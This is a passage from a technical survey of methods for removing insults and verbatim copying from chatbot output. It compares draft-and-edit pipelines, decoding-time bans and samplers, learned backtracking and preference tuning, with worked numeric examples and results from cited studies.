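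Here *x* is the draft, *y* is the edit and *e* is a token's embedding. The cosine is 1 for identical embeddings. BERTScore repeats the calculation from the edit to the draft and combines the two results in the same way as F1. If "idiotic" and "great" have a similarity of 0.5 and the other 13 words match perfectly, the score is 13.5/14, or 0.96, so reversing the meaning lowers the score by only 0.04.

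Similarity scores also favour editors that change very little. MaRCo failed on about 95% of the comments in Ke and colleagues' test, yet its outputs had the highest average similarity to the originals on both datasets. Tang and colleagues noticed that similarity scores also favour toxic continuations of a toxic opening, because these are more similar to the opening.

The next table shows a joint score for three edits of the refund sentence. The score is the product of non-toxicity (1 minus the toxicity score), BERTScore and the share of words kept. The share of words kept is exact, but the other inputs are invented, and some come from the earlier example with energies.

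| Edit | Toxicity | Perplexity | BERTScore | Words kept | Joint score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Your plan was great, but you can still get a refund within 30 days." | 0.01 | 7.9 | 0.96 | 93% | 0.89 |
| "Your plan was risky, but you can still get a refund within 30 days." | 0.03 | 6.9 | 0.97 | 93% | 0.87 |
| "You can still get a refund within 30 days." | 0.01 | 6.0 | 0.90 | 64% | 0.57 |

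The reversed sentence gets the best joint score. The sentence that leaves out the remark about the plan gets by far the worst, although everything in it is true and useful to the customer.

### How well scores match human judgement

In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) compared automatic scores with native speakers' ratings of 16,600 rewrites of toxic comments, produced by 20 systems in nine languages. The speakers had rated the rewrites for fluency, toxicity and whether they kept the meaning. The standard joint score multiplied a classifier's probability that the rewrite was harmless, the rewrite's similarity to the original, and chrF, which measures how many short character sequences the rewrite shares with one written by a human. In every language, this score agreed with the human ratings less well than two newer joint scores did.

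One weak component was chrF, which researchers had been using to measure fluency. Its correlation with human fluency ratings was close to zero in five languages, including English. That makes sense, since a fluent rewrite can share few words with the one a person wrote.

GPT-4.1 mini's judgments of toxicity agreed well with people's in all nine languages, and Llama 3.3 70B was the best judge of fluency in four. But for preserved meaning, a formula based on embeddings did better than the general-purpose models in six languages. That formula requires a human rewrite of each text, which a chatbot's operator won't have. Plain similarity between the original and the edited text doesn't require one, and it matched people's judgments better than the other automatic formulas in five languages.

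*Mind the Style Gap* (2025) gives a reason not to rely on plain similarity scores. On its 500 test examples, which combine errors in content with large changes of style, many similarity scores had no correlation with human judgement unless they took account of the intended change in style. Results probably differ between studies because of the test data. Similarity scores can easily separate a light edit from a garbled one, but they can't distinguish "risky" from "great" when both replace the same word.

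Toxicity classifiers can also rank systems differently than people do. Bhan and colleagues had five people rank rewrites by four systems for 20 texts from each of three datasets. On DynaHate, people found MaRCo's rewrites less toxic than ParaGeDi's, but the classifier gave MaRCo a higher average toxicity (0.30 versus 0.14). Twenty texts are too few to settle which system is better, but the disagreement is a good reason not to rely on one classifier.

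Automatic scores are more dependable for comparing systems than for judging single outputs. In *CUS-QA* (2025), which covers answers to factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B's average scores for whole systems mostly correlated with human judgement at above 0.95. For single answers, language models' scores correlated with human judgement at about 0.6 to 0.8. A model judge is therefore better at comparing two editors over a thousand drafts than at deciding whether to send a particular sentence. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites evidence that model judges agree more closely with people when they have to explain their ratings, but are inconsistent when compared with experts.

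### The end of Perspective API

Many published toxicity scores, including those for MaRCo, XDetox and LASER-EDIT, come from Perspective API. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the API's last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw accepted new requests for access only until February 2026.

Scores from different years were already hard to compare, because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. In a 2023 test described by Hartmann and colleagues, Pozzobon and colleagues used a later version of the model to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that the CMD and LASER-EDIT experiments also used. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A newer detoxification method could therefore look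 better than an older one only because Jigsaw had changed the scoring. Comparisons within one paper are safer if the researchers scored all the systems at about the same time.

Hartmann and colleagues cite research showing that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of its input. A 400-token answer has roughly 1,600 characters, so an insult in its last paragraph would not affect the score.

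After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to score new edits with it. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million existing texts from 77 datasets. To compare a new editor with MaRCo, researchers will have to run both on the same drafts and score the results with the same classifier.

For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public weights. They find no existing classifier that meets all their requirements. Detoxify, an open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so probably makes many of the same mistakes as Perspective. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name. Operators who use Perspective as a locator or checker will also need new thresholds when they switch classifiers, because a score of 0.5 from one doesn't mean the same as 0.5 from another.

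### Auditing a pipeline

An audit should start with a random sample of the responses that the pipeline edited, to check for damage by the editor, and another of those it released unchanged, to check for unwanted content that the locator missed.

The second sample has to be large. If reviewers find no insults in 300 unchanged responses, the true rate could still be about 1%, since the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. If the pipeline leaves 950,000 responses unchanged, up to 9,500 of them could contain insults. Reviewers can find misses faster by also reading responses that scored just below the threshold, as long as they report those separately.

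An automatic judge can cover many more responses than people can read, but it should be one that the pipeline didn't use for locating, editing or checking. Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers labelled training data with Perspective and then graded the resulting models with it, which hid Perspective's errors. The auditor should also check that the judge wasn't trained on the same comments as the pipeline's classifiers. To test the judge, the auditor can add known failures to the sample, such as "Your plan was great", and count how many it catches.

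People should compare the draft and the edit side by side, with the customer's message in view. A single overall rating would hide the kind of damage, so they should answer four separate questions:

- Is the unwanted content gone?
- Does the edit add or reverse a claim?
- Is any useful information missing?
- Does the text read naturally?

At least two people should rate each pair, and the auditor should report their disagreements instead of just averaging the ratings. The choice of raters can affect the result. Bhan and colleagues cite research by Sap and colleagues (2022) in which conservative annotators were more likely to label African American English as toxic and less likely to label anti-Black comments as harmful.

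The auditor should also report results separately for each language, dialect and topic. If 4% of edits damage the meaning overall, the rate could be 2% for nine tenths of customers and 22% for the tenth who write in a particular dialect. A random sample of 300 edits would include only about 30 from the smaller group, so the auditor should sample more of that group's edits and have speakers of the dialect rate them. Scores can also differ greatly between languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

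### Keeping the unedited drafts

Editing removes insults from what customers read but doesn't make the model less likely to write them. If the chatbot insults customers in 5% of its drafts and the pipeline removes 98% of the insults, customers see an insult in 0.1% of responses. If an update to the model triples the rate in drafts to 15%, the rate customers see rises to 0.3%. An auditor who reads 300 released responses would expect to find 0.3 insults before the update and 0.9 after it, too small a difference to notice. In 300 drafts, the auditor would expect to find 15 before the update and 45 after it.

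Developers need to know if a model's drafts start to contain more insults, because the same model may run in a product that has no pipeline, or the pipeline may fail. More insults can also indicate a broader fault, such as worse advice, that no locator is designed to detect. Developers who see only the edited responses have little reason to investigate.

The share of drafts that the locator flags is a useful warning, but it also changes when someone adjusts the threshold or replaces the locator. If the operator has kept the drafts, an auditor can run the same locator on old and new ones to check whether the model has changed. The pipeline should therefore store each draft with its marked spans, every attempted edit, all scores, and the versions of the models and prompts that produced them.

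Stored drafts may contain customers' personal details as well as the text the pipeline removed, so the operator should limit who can read them and delete them after a set period. Hartmann and colleagues reduced a similar risk in their archive by publishing record identifiers and scores without the texts. An operator could keep the scores for years and the drafts for a few months, although nobody could then rescore the deleted drafts with a better classifier.

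## Comparison with constraints applied during decoding

A decoding-time constraint removes unwanted content while the model is still writing, so there is no finished draft to repair. A program changes the probabilities of the next token, or deletes tokens the model has already written. The simplest constraints take almost no computation and can guarantee that a particular word never appears, but the program has to act before the sentence is complete.

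### Banning tokens and strings

To ban a token, the program lowers its logit by a large amount, such as 100, which makes its probability practically zero. The remaining probabilities then grow in proportion until they add up to one. After "Your plan was", the model gave "idiotic" a probability of 0.83 and "risky" 0.17, so it always writes "risky" when "idiotic" is banned.

Banning a word made of several tokens can block other words too. If the model splits "idiotic" into "idi" and "otic", the program has to ban "idi", and the model can no longer write "idiom" either. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) tested token bans on phrases that language models overuse in fiction, such as "voice barely above a whisper". With 8,000 patterns banned, GPT-5's rating of Gemma 3 12B's writing quality fell from 68 to 28 out of 100. The stories became repetitive, misspelled and incoherent.

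A more precise method blocks a token only when it would complete a forbidden string. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a version called MemFree, which stores runs of tokens from protected texts in a Bloom filter. Each time the model proposes a token, the program checks whether the filter contains the run that the token would complete. If it does, the program sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another. For example, if the filter holds the six-token run "you can still get a refund", the model can write "you can still get a", but the next word can't be "refund".

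Each new token needs only one lookup, and the filter can be small. Ippolito and colleagues covered about 800 gigabytes of training text with a 1.6-gigabyte filter by storing only ten-token runs that occur repeatedly.

A model blocked from copying text verbatim during decoding can change one token and then go on copying. Ippolito and colleagues found near-copies in which the model had misspelled a word, changed the punctuation or written "&" for "and". Similarly, if "idiotic" is banned, the model can write "stupid" instead.

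### Shifting probabilities with a second model

Other methods make unwanted tokens less likely without banning them. *DExperts* (2021) combines a model's logits with those of a clean-text model and a toxic-text model, much as MaRCo does to fill gaps, but for every token as the model writes. Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, use only a toxic model and work with probabilities instead of logits:

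$$P = P_{model} + \alpha (P_{model} - P_{toxic})$$

α sets how strongly the toxic model influences the result. The program changes negative results to zero and rescales the rest. Suppose the toxic model gives "idiotic" a probability of 0.95 and the chatbot gives it 0.83. With α set to 5, as in the main experiments, the new probability is 0.83 + 5 × (0.83 − 0.95), or 0.23, so the customer would still read the insult in almost a quarter of responses. With α set to 7, the probability falls to zero.

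Raising α also damages the text. In tests with GPT-2 Large, raising α from 1 to 5 lowered the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 17.2% to 11.5%. Raising it further to 9 lowered that share by less than one more percentage point, while perplexity rose steadily, from 22.5 at the lowest setting to 29.6 at the highest. GPT-2 is obsolete, but any method that pushes a model away from its original token probabilities faces this trade-off.

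FUDGE, which Yang and Klein published in 2021, uses a classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished version will be acceptable. FUDGE multiplies each candidate token's probability by the classifier's prediction for the text with that token added.

Reversed context-aware decoding, or R-CAD, applies a similar idea to copying. It retrieves a protected passage that the response might copy, then computes the logits with and without that passage in the model's context:

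$$P(x_t) = \text{softmax}\left((1+\alpha)\, z_t^{without} - \alpha\, z_t^{with}\right)$$

This steers the model away from the passage's facts as well as its wording. Suppose the refund period in the passage is 30 days. The token "30" has a logit of 5 without the passage and 8 with it, while "14" has logits of 4 and 3. With α at 1, the total is 2 × 5 − 8 = 2 for "30" and 2 × 4 − 3 = 5 for "14", so the model will probably output the wrong deadline to the customer.

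### How a ban changes the rest of the text

Banning a word also changes how often the model writes the words that lead up to it. Suppose a model writes only two words. The first is A or B with equal probability, and an unwanted second word follows A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. Out of 100 texts, 5 of the 50 that start with A are acceptable, as are 45 of the 50 that start with B. In the ideal distribution, A therefore starts 5 of the 50 acceptable texts, or 10%.

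| Method | Texts starting with A | Texts starting with B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal distribution | 10% | 90% |
| Ban the unwanted word | 50% | 50% |
| Edit only the second word | 50% | 50% |
| Redraw both words until the text is acceptable | 10% | 90% |

The ban takes effect only after the model has chosen the first word, so it can't make A less common. Editing the second word doesn't change the first, so A stays just as common. Redrawing throws away most of the texts that start with A, which restores the right proportion of first words.

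Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give a formula for the size of the distortion. If the model gives the allowed tokens a total probability of *a_t* at position *t*, then a ban changes the probability of an acceptable text *x* from *p(x)* to

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)}{a_1 \times a_2 \times \cdots \times a_T}$$

The acceptable text that starts with A has an original probability of 0.05, and after A the model gives allowed words a total probability of only 0.1. The ban raises the text's probability to 0.05/0.1, or 0.5. The acceptable text that starts with B rises from 0.45 to 0.45/0.9, which is also 0.5. The ban therefore boosts texts most where the model gave allowed words the least probability.

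The effect also occurs when the unwanted text isn't offensive. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes three random binary digits, exactly one of which must be 1. The three valid strings should be equally common, but with token-level constraints, 100 appears half the time and 010 and 001 a quarter each. This happens because the model starts with 1 half the time, and 100 is the only valid string that starts with 1.

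Redrawing avoids the distortion but is slow when acceptable texts are rare. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), this inefficiency led researchers to use token-level constraints.

A method that looks ahead, such as FUDGE, could correct the proportions without redrawing. If its classifier correctly predicted a 10% chance of an acceptable text after A and 90% after B, the program would multiply each by 0.5 and rescale, so A would start exactly 10% of texts. But the result depends on the classifier's accuracy, and the classifier predicts from only a few words. If it predicted 30% and 70% instead, A would start 30% of texts.

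A span edit has the same bias as a ban when the text it keeps made the unwanted word likely, as with "Your plan was", which the model usually follows with an insult. If the unwanted word followed A and B equally often, neither a ban nor an edit would change how many texts start with A. Editing should therefore cause little distortion when the unwanted word could turn up anywhere, as with a swear word used for emphasis.

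A wider span lets the editor change the first word too. To reach the ideal distribution, it would have to change A to B in eight of every nine unacceptable drafts that start with A. This would correct the proportions but discard much of the drafts' content.

### What the text after the gap adds

An editor can use the words on both sides of a gap, while a sampler has only the words on the left. For a candidate word *w*, the text on the right adds a second factor:

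$$p(w \mid \text{left}, \text{right}) \propto p(w \mid \text{left}) \times p(\text{right} \mid \text{left}, w)$$

Suppose that, once insults are excluded, the model assigns equal probability to "risky" and "great" after "Your plan was". The rest of the sentence, "but you can still get a refund within 30 days", has a probability of 0.010 after "risky" and 0.001 after "great". An editor that takes this ending into account should choose "risky" 91% of the time, while a sampler chooses it half the time because it picks the word before the ending is generated.

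The sampler's sentence will still make sense, because the model writes the ending afterwards. It might continue "Your plan was great, and I'm sorry the shop let you down." But the model may never mention the refund. An editor keeps that information because it is already in the draft.

Banning a word during decoding works better than editing it out afterward when later sentences depend on that word. If a draft uses "idiotic" and then adds "I know that's a harsh word", an editor that changes "idiotic" to "risky" may leave the apology in place. With "idiotic" banned, the model writes "risky" from the start and has no reason to apologize.

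### Going back to the start of a phrase

Paech and colleagues' Antislop sampler waits until a whole banned phrase has appeared, then returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. Because it reacts only to complete phrases, it can ban "catatonic" without banning "cat". It can also detect patterns with variable parts, such as "It's not X, it's Y".

An operator can set how strongly the sampler discourages a phrase. With a strength *s* between 0 and 1, the new probability of the first token is

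$$p_{new} = p_{old} \times 10^{-10s}$$

A strength of 1 divides the probability by ten billion, which is effectively a complete ban. Lower values give a soft ban, which lets the model use the phrase when it has no good alternative.

Paech and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks for an essay on tapestry weaving when "tapestry" is on the list. The model writes "The art of" and gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99, while the next most likely word, "Mural", has 0.0005. At a strength of 0.2, the sampler divides the probability of "Tapestry" by 100, to 0.0099. It also discards any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one. "Mural" is now about a twentieth as likely as "Tapestry", so the sampler discards it and writes "Tapestry" again. It then ignores the violation at that position to avoid going back forever.

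The same settings remove the insult from the refund sentence. The probability of "idiotic" falls from 0.83 to 0.0083, about a twentieth of the 0.17 for "risky", so the sampler discards "idiotic". A soft ban works well for clichés but is unreliable for slurs, because a model that gives a slur nearly all of the probability will still write it.

In tests with Gemma 3 12B, the sampler removed every pattern on lists of up to 8,000, and GPT-5 rated the writing slightly higher than the original model's. This is strong evidence that token banning made the writing worse by blocking harmless words, not because the list was long. Paech and colleagues tested only creative writing and left toxic text to future work.

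The sampler is slow because each return to an earlier token discards the tokens generated after it. Throughput fell by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures, since few operators need such long lists. Part of the loss comes from software that generates text in chunks and checks each chunk only when it is complete. An editing pipeline would be slow on this task too, because it would have to edit nearly every story.

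Going back does not remove the bias in the A and B example. If the banned phrase is only the second word, the sampler keeps the first word, and A still starts half the texts. If the operator instead bans the two-word phrase that starts with A, the sampler goes back to A and replaces it with B. Only 5% of texts then start with A, compared with an ideal of 9% for this narrower rule (5 of the 55 acceptable texts), because the sampler never picks A again after going back.

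### Models that learn to go back

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to write a special reset token when a response becomes unsafe and then start again. The software deletes the abandoned response, so the user sees only the new one.

Training had two stages. In the first, the models learned from examples to follow an unsafe beginning with a reset and a safe response, but not to write the unsafe beginning. In the second, preference tuning rewarded useful resets and discouraged needless ones. After the first stage alone, Llama 3 8B reset in only 0.2% of its responses to the test prompts. After both stages, it reset in about half of them, and 1.5% of its responses were unsafe, compared with 5.2% for a model with the same training but no resets.

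When the models chose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, one response from the backtracking model was also safer on average than the safer of two from the ordinary model. However, the classifier Llama Guard 2 both selected the training examples and judged the results, so the models may partly have learned what that classifier accepts.

On these prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first useful word, and the system produced about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of this slowdown with little loss of safety. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests.

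Restarting the response makes sense when all of it is harmful. For the refund sentence, a restart would delete the mention of 30 days along with the insult. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) raises this objection for long answers, where a reset could discard pages of good text because of one phrase. Its method, BSAFE, trains the model to go back to the phrase and replace it.

*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the command. The model writes one token for the type of violation and another for the number of tokens to delete, then continues. After "Your plan was idiotic", it could signal toxicity, delete one token and write "risky, but you can still get a refund within 30 days." The software needs to hold back only a few tokens from the user. The new command used about 73 fewer tokens per correction than BSAFE's original format, which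 repeats the bad passage before replacing it. This saved roughly three seconds per correction on a hosted model.

To create training examples, Sel and colleagues inserted harmful passages into good answers. They therefore knew exactly how much the model should delete and how the answer should continue. A second stage used rewards from a language model that checked each response:

| What the model does | Reward |
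| --- | --- |
| Writes a safe response without going back | +1 |
| Deletes unsafe text and continues well | +1 |
| Deletes unsafe text but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes text that was safe | −0.5 |
| Leaves unsafe text in place | −1 |

Scores on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics stayed within half a percentage point of the original models' scores. But those tests barely measure the quality of ordinary conversation, which the wrong training data can damage. A model trained on data made by BSAFE's older method won 28% of comparisons with an ordinary model, while one trained on the new examples won 49%.

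Training took about 800 GPU hours per model, whereas Son and colleagues trained their toxicity locator in about four. An operator can keep using the locator when the chatbot's model changes.

In both systems, the deleted words stay in the model's context after they disappear from the user's screen. An ordinary model tends to continue in their tone, but Zhang, Chi and colleagues suggest that having the failed attempt in context can help a trained model write something safer. This may be an advantage over an editor given only a mask.

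### Comparisons on the same texts

Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared how well BloomScrub, MemFree and R-CAD stopped models trained on news articles from copying those articles. BloomScrub detects and rewrites quotations after the draft is complete. The table shows the length in characters of the longest string that any response copied from the true continuation of its article, along with quality scores from 1 to 5, where higher is better.

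| Method | Longest copy, New York Times | Relevance | Avoiding invented facts | Longest copy, CNN and Daily Mail | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 542 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 314 | 3.5 |
| MemFree | 73 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 164 | 3.4 |
| R-CAD | 291 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 218 | 2.7 |
| BloomScrub | 54 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 50 | 3.3 |

BloomScrub targets every quotation of 50 characters or more, so it is almost bound to leave only short copies. Its quality scores, which stayed close to MemFree's, are more informative. The length of MemFree's longest copies is surprising, since a ban on six-token runs should stop most copying after about 25 characters. The model may have split some words into different tokens from those in the index, causing the lookup to fail.

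The longest copied passage reflects only the single worst response, and methods can rank differently on typical responses. On a combined measure of average similarity to the CNN and Daily Mail articles, R-CAD won 65% of comparisons with other methods, while BloomScrub won 53%. But R-CAD's responses were much less relevant.

R-CAD also produced broken words, such as "windsstrengthened" and "inicalsculatedayd". An editor that rewrites the whole text is unlikely to make this mistake, because nothing interferes with its choice of tokens. MemFree's failures were milder. In one weather report, it avoided a match by writing "forecast" for "forecasted" and adding an extra space, then copied most of the rest. BloomScrub's rewrites are fluent but can change facts, as when one called the official an "infamous chemical engineer".

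Son and colleagues compared their energy-guided editor with MuCoLa, which uses gradients to adjust the embeddings of the whole output until it satisfies a constraint. On toxic drafts, both succeeded more than 96% of the time. MuCoLa's texts were more fluent, but it ran less than half as fast. On contradictions, MuCoLa succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 95% for the editor with smoothing. It also preserved less of the draft, with a BERTScore of 0.55 compared with 0.72. The comparison is slightly unfair to MuCoLa, because the researchers adapted it to start from a finished draft, which it doesn't normally do.

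### Writing a draft first, then applying the constraint

Reddy and colleagues combine the two approaches. In their method, a model first writes a draft with no restrictions. The same model or a smaller one then writes the final answer under a token-level constraint, with the draft in its context.

One method, designed for answers in strict formats such as JSON, has the model write a draft before the constraints are applied. A JSON answer has to start with a brace, but a model that would usually begin with "Ok" may give the brace a probability of only 0.01. Forcing the brace then adds log(1/0.01), or 4.6, to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, and every other forced token adds its own amount. When the context already contains a finished draft, the likely next step is to put the answer into the required format, so the brace becomes much more probable and forcing it adds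 little to the divergence.

In one example, the model has to solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 and return only the answer in JSON. Under the constraint alone, it has no room to work out the last steps and answers 27, which is the value of 2*x* − 1. When it writes a draft first, it correctly answers 14.

On the GSM8K mathematics problems, drafting first raised the accuracy of a model with one billion parameters from 15.2% to 39.0%, and that of a model with 14 billion parameters from 86.4% to 95.2%. A separate test on harder problems suggests that the constraint itself causes most of the loss in accuracy. The larger model scored 76.0% with an ordinary prompt, 70.8% when the prompt described the format, and 47.6% when a program also enforced it.

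The second step is mostly copying, so a small model can do it. When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the drafts and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the final answers, accuracy on GSM8K was about 91%, higher than that of the 14-billion-parameter model under the constraint alone. This supports using a small editor in a draft-and-edit pipeline when the draft already contains the right information.

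Reddy and colleagues did not test their method on banned content, where it could work differently. A draft makes the tokens of a required format more likely, but if it contains a banned word such as "idiotic", it makes that word more likely too. When the model reaches that point in its second version, it may give all the allowed words a combined probability of only 0.01. The ban would then distort the choice more than it would have without a draft. An operator could avoid this by masking the insult in the draft before the second step, which would make the method very close to a draft-and-edit pipeline with a large language model as the editor.

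### Who can use each method

Many companies use a commercial model that returns little besides text. They can't apply most decoding-time constraints, because these require reading or changing token probabilities.

| Method | What the operator needs |
| --- | --- |
| Token ban or MemFree | A way to change token probabilities as the model writes |
| DExperts and similar methods | All token probabilities, and auxiliary models that split text into the same tokens |
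| R-CAD | All token probabilities and the protected texts themselves |
| Antislop sampler | The most likely tokens at each position, with their probabilities |
| Learned backtracking | The model's weights, for further training |
| Draft-and-edit pipeline | The text of the draft |

The Antislop sampler can work through a commercial API, but only if the API can continue a partial text and return the most likely tokens with their probabilities. BloomScrub doesn't need the protected texts after building its index, which helps an operator that is allowed to check output against a publisher's books but not to keep copies of them.

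An operator that can't control the chatbot's tokens can still ban listed insults such as "idiotic" and "stupid" while the editor fills the gap, if the editor is an open model on the operator's own computers. This would have stopped Qwen2.5-7B from putting "stupid" back into the Darwin Awards passage. A slow sampler is also much less of a problem in the editor than in the chatbot, because the editor runs only on flagged drafts and may have to write only a few words. The checker still has to read the result, because the editor can insult the customer without using a banned word, for example by calling the customer's plan a joke.

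## Comparison with preference tuning

Preference tuning trains a model further on pairs of responses in which people or a program have marked one as better. The model becomes more likely to write responses like the better ones. After this training, the shop's chatbot would call fewer plans idiotic in its drafts, so the pipeline would have less to repair.

### Direct preference optimisation

In an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer. They then train the language model to earn high predicted rewards without moving far from its original behaviour. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model and learn from the pairs directly. Their method, DPO, minimises this loss for each pair:

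$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{ref}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{ref}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here *y⁺* is the preferred response, *y⁻* the rejected one, *π* the model in training and *π_ref* a frozen copy of the original model. The term in brackets measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how quickly the loss levels off as the bracketed term grows.

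A draft and its edit can serve as a preference pair. Suppose the edited sentence, with "risky", is preferred and the draft, with "idiotic", is rejected. Before training, the model gives "idiotic" a probability of 0.80 after "Your plan was", "risky" 0.16 and "great" 0.04, and the rest of the sentence has the same probability after each of the three words. The table shows two possible results of training with β = 0.1.

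| | Before training | Result A | Result B | Ideal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "idiotic" | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0 |
| "risky" | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| "great" | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |

In both results, "risky" has become 20 times as likely relative to "idiotic", so the loss is the same. But in result B the preferred word, "risky", is half as likely as before, and the chatbot praises nearly every plan. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it doesn't determine where the freed probability goes. With β at 1, the same change would reduce the loss to 0.05, so further training would do little to widen the gap.

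In theory, DPO has a much better target. Rafailov and colleagues derive it from the reinforcement learning objective. The best solution to that objective multiplies each response's original probability by exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the reward, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. If acceptable responses earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the acceptable ones keep their proportions, as in the ideal distribution. At a β of 0.1, each unacceptable response becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to the acceptable ones. But the training pairs cover very few of the possible responses. For example, a comparison of "idiotic" with "risky" contains no information about "great".

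### Where the probability goes in practice

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found results like B even in very simple training. Their prompts asked models whether they agreed with a statement, and they trained the models, one prompt at a time, to prefer one single-word answer over another. The probability of the preferred answer fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

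The same effect can make a model less safe. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests, the share it refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) measured how DPO changed the probabilities of whole responses. In Pythia-410M, a very small model, DPO lowered the average log probability of preferred responses by 11.9, which makes a typical one about 150,000 times less likely. The average fell by 26.4 for rejected responses and 27.6 for unrelated ones, while the responses that were already most likely became more so. Because the gap between preferred and rejected responses grew by 14.5, a developer who looked only at the gap would have thought the training had gone well.

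Their remedy weakens the push against a rejected response once that response is improbable. With it, preferred responses rose slightly and unrelated ones fell by only 1.4 to 3.9. It also helped in models of up to seven billion parameters, so DPO's problem seems partly fixable.

*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that the freed probability may also go to unwanted responses outside the pair, particularly ones that were already likely. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), raising the probability of one response also raises that of others with similar meanings. This helps if raising "risky" also raises "a bit risky", but across many pairs these effects can interfere and make the preferred responses less likely.

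Preference tuning can lower the probability of the preferred response, and draft-and-edit pairs may be especially prone to this problem. Razin and colleagues show that the preferred response tends to lose more probability when the model represents the two responses similarly, and a draft and its edit may differ by one word. They recommend removing the most similar pairs from the training data, which could remove most of the edits.

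The words before the edit also cancel out of the loss, because they have the same probability in both versions. If both versions begin "Your plan was", training on the pair doesn't directly make the model comment on customers' plans less often, and neither do bans or span edits.

### Final-token preference optimisation

Paech and colleagues designed a narrower method, final-token preference optimisation (FTPO), for removing overused phrases. Its training pairs come from their Antislop sampler, which records a banned phrase's first token as rejected and the other plausible tokens as chosen whenever it goes back to the start of that phrase. Gemma 3 12B, for instance, uses the name "Elara" in stories about 85,000 times as often as people do. A training example might end at "Once upon a time, Princess", with "Elara" rejected and "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde" among the chosen tokens.

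The loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{pref} + \lambda_1 L_{target} + \lambda_2 L_{other}$$

The preference term pushes each chosen token's logit above the rejected token's by a margin *m*:

$$L_{pref} = \frac{\sum_c w_c \log(1+e^{m-\Delta_c})}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad w_c = \text{clamp}\left(\frac{m-\Delta_c}{m},\,0,\,1\right)$$

Δ is the chosen token's logit minus the rejected token's, and "clamp" keeps the weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the margin is 2 and, partway through training, the rejected token "idiotic" has a logit of 3, while the chosen tokens "risky" and "unwise" have logits of 4 and 2. "Risky" leads by 1, so its penalty is 1.31 and its weight is 0.5. "Unwise" trails by 1, so its penalty is 3.05 and its weight is 1. The weighted average is 2.47. Once "risky" leads by 2, its weight is zero and this term stops increasing its lead.

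The target term limits how far the chosen and rejected logits can move from their original values:

$$L_{target} = \text{average over chosen and rejected tokens of } \max(|y-y_{ref}|-\tau,\,0)^2$$

Changes smaller than τ cost nothing. If τ is 1, lowering the logit of "idiotic" by 3 costs (3 − 1)², or 4.

The last term covers the rest of the vocabulary and has no free zone:

$$L_{other} = \text{average over all other tokens of } (y-y_{ref})^2$$

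This term controls where the removed probability goes. If the other tokens' logits don't change, their probabilities all change by the same factor, so they keep their proportions to each other. A penalty on probabilities would work less well, because removing "idiotic" necessarily raises the probability of other words, which the penalty would discourage.

FTPO doesn't check what the chosen words mean. The sampler could offer both "risky" and "great" as alternatives to "idiotic", and training would then make both more likely. This hardly matters when the task is to replace one princess's name with another.

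### The same pairs with DPO

Paech and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B with FTPO and with DPO on the same pairs, using lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 banned patterns. Both methods changed only the last five layers and the output layer. Training stopped early if the model preferred the chosen tokens in 85% of pairs. In the next table, suppression is the reduction in banned patterns on new writing prompts, and diversity is the variety of words relative to the original model. GPT-5 scored writing quality, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored long stories of about 30,000 tokens.

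| Training | Suppression | Writing quality | Long stories | Diversity | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 88.8% |
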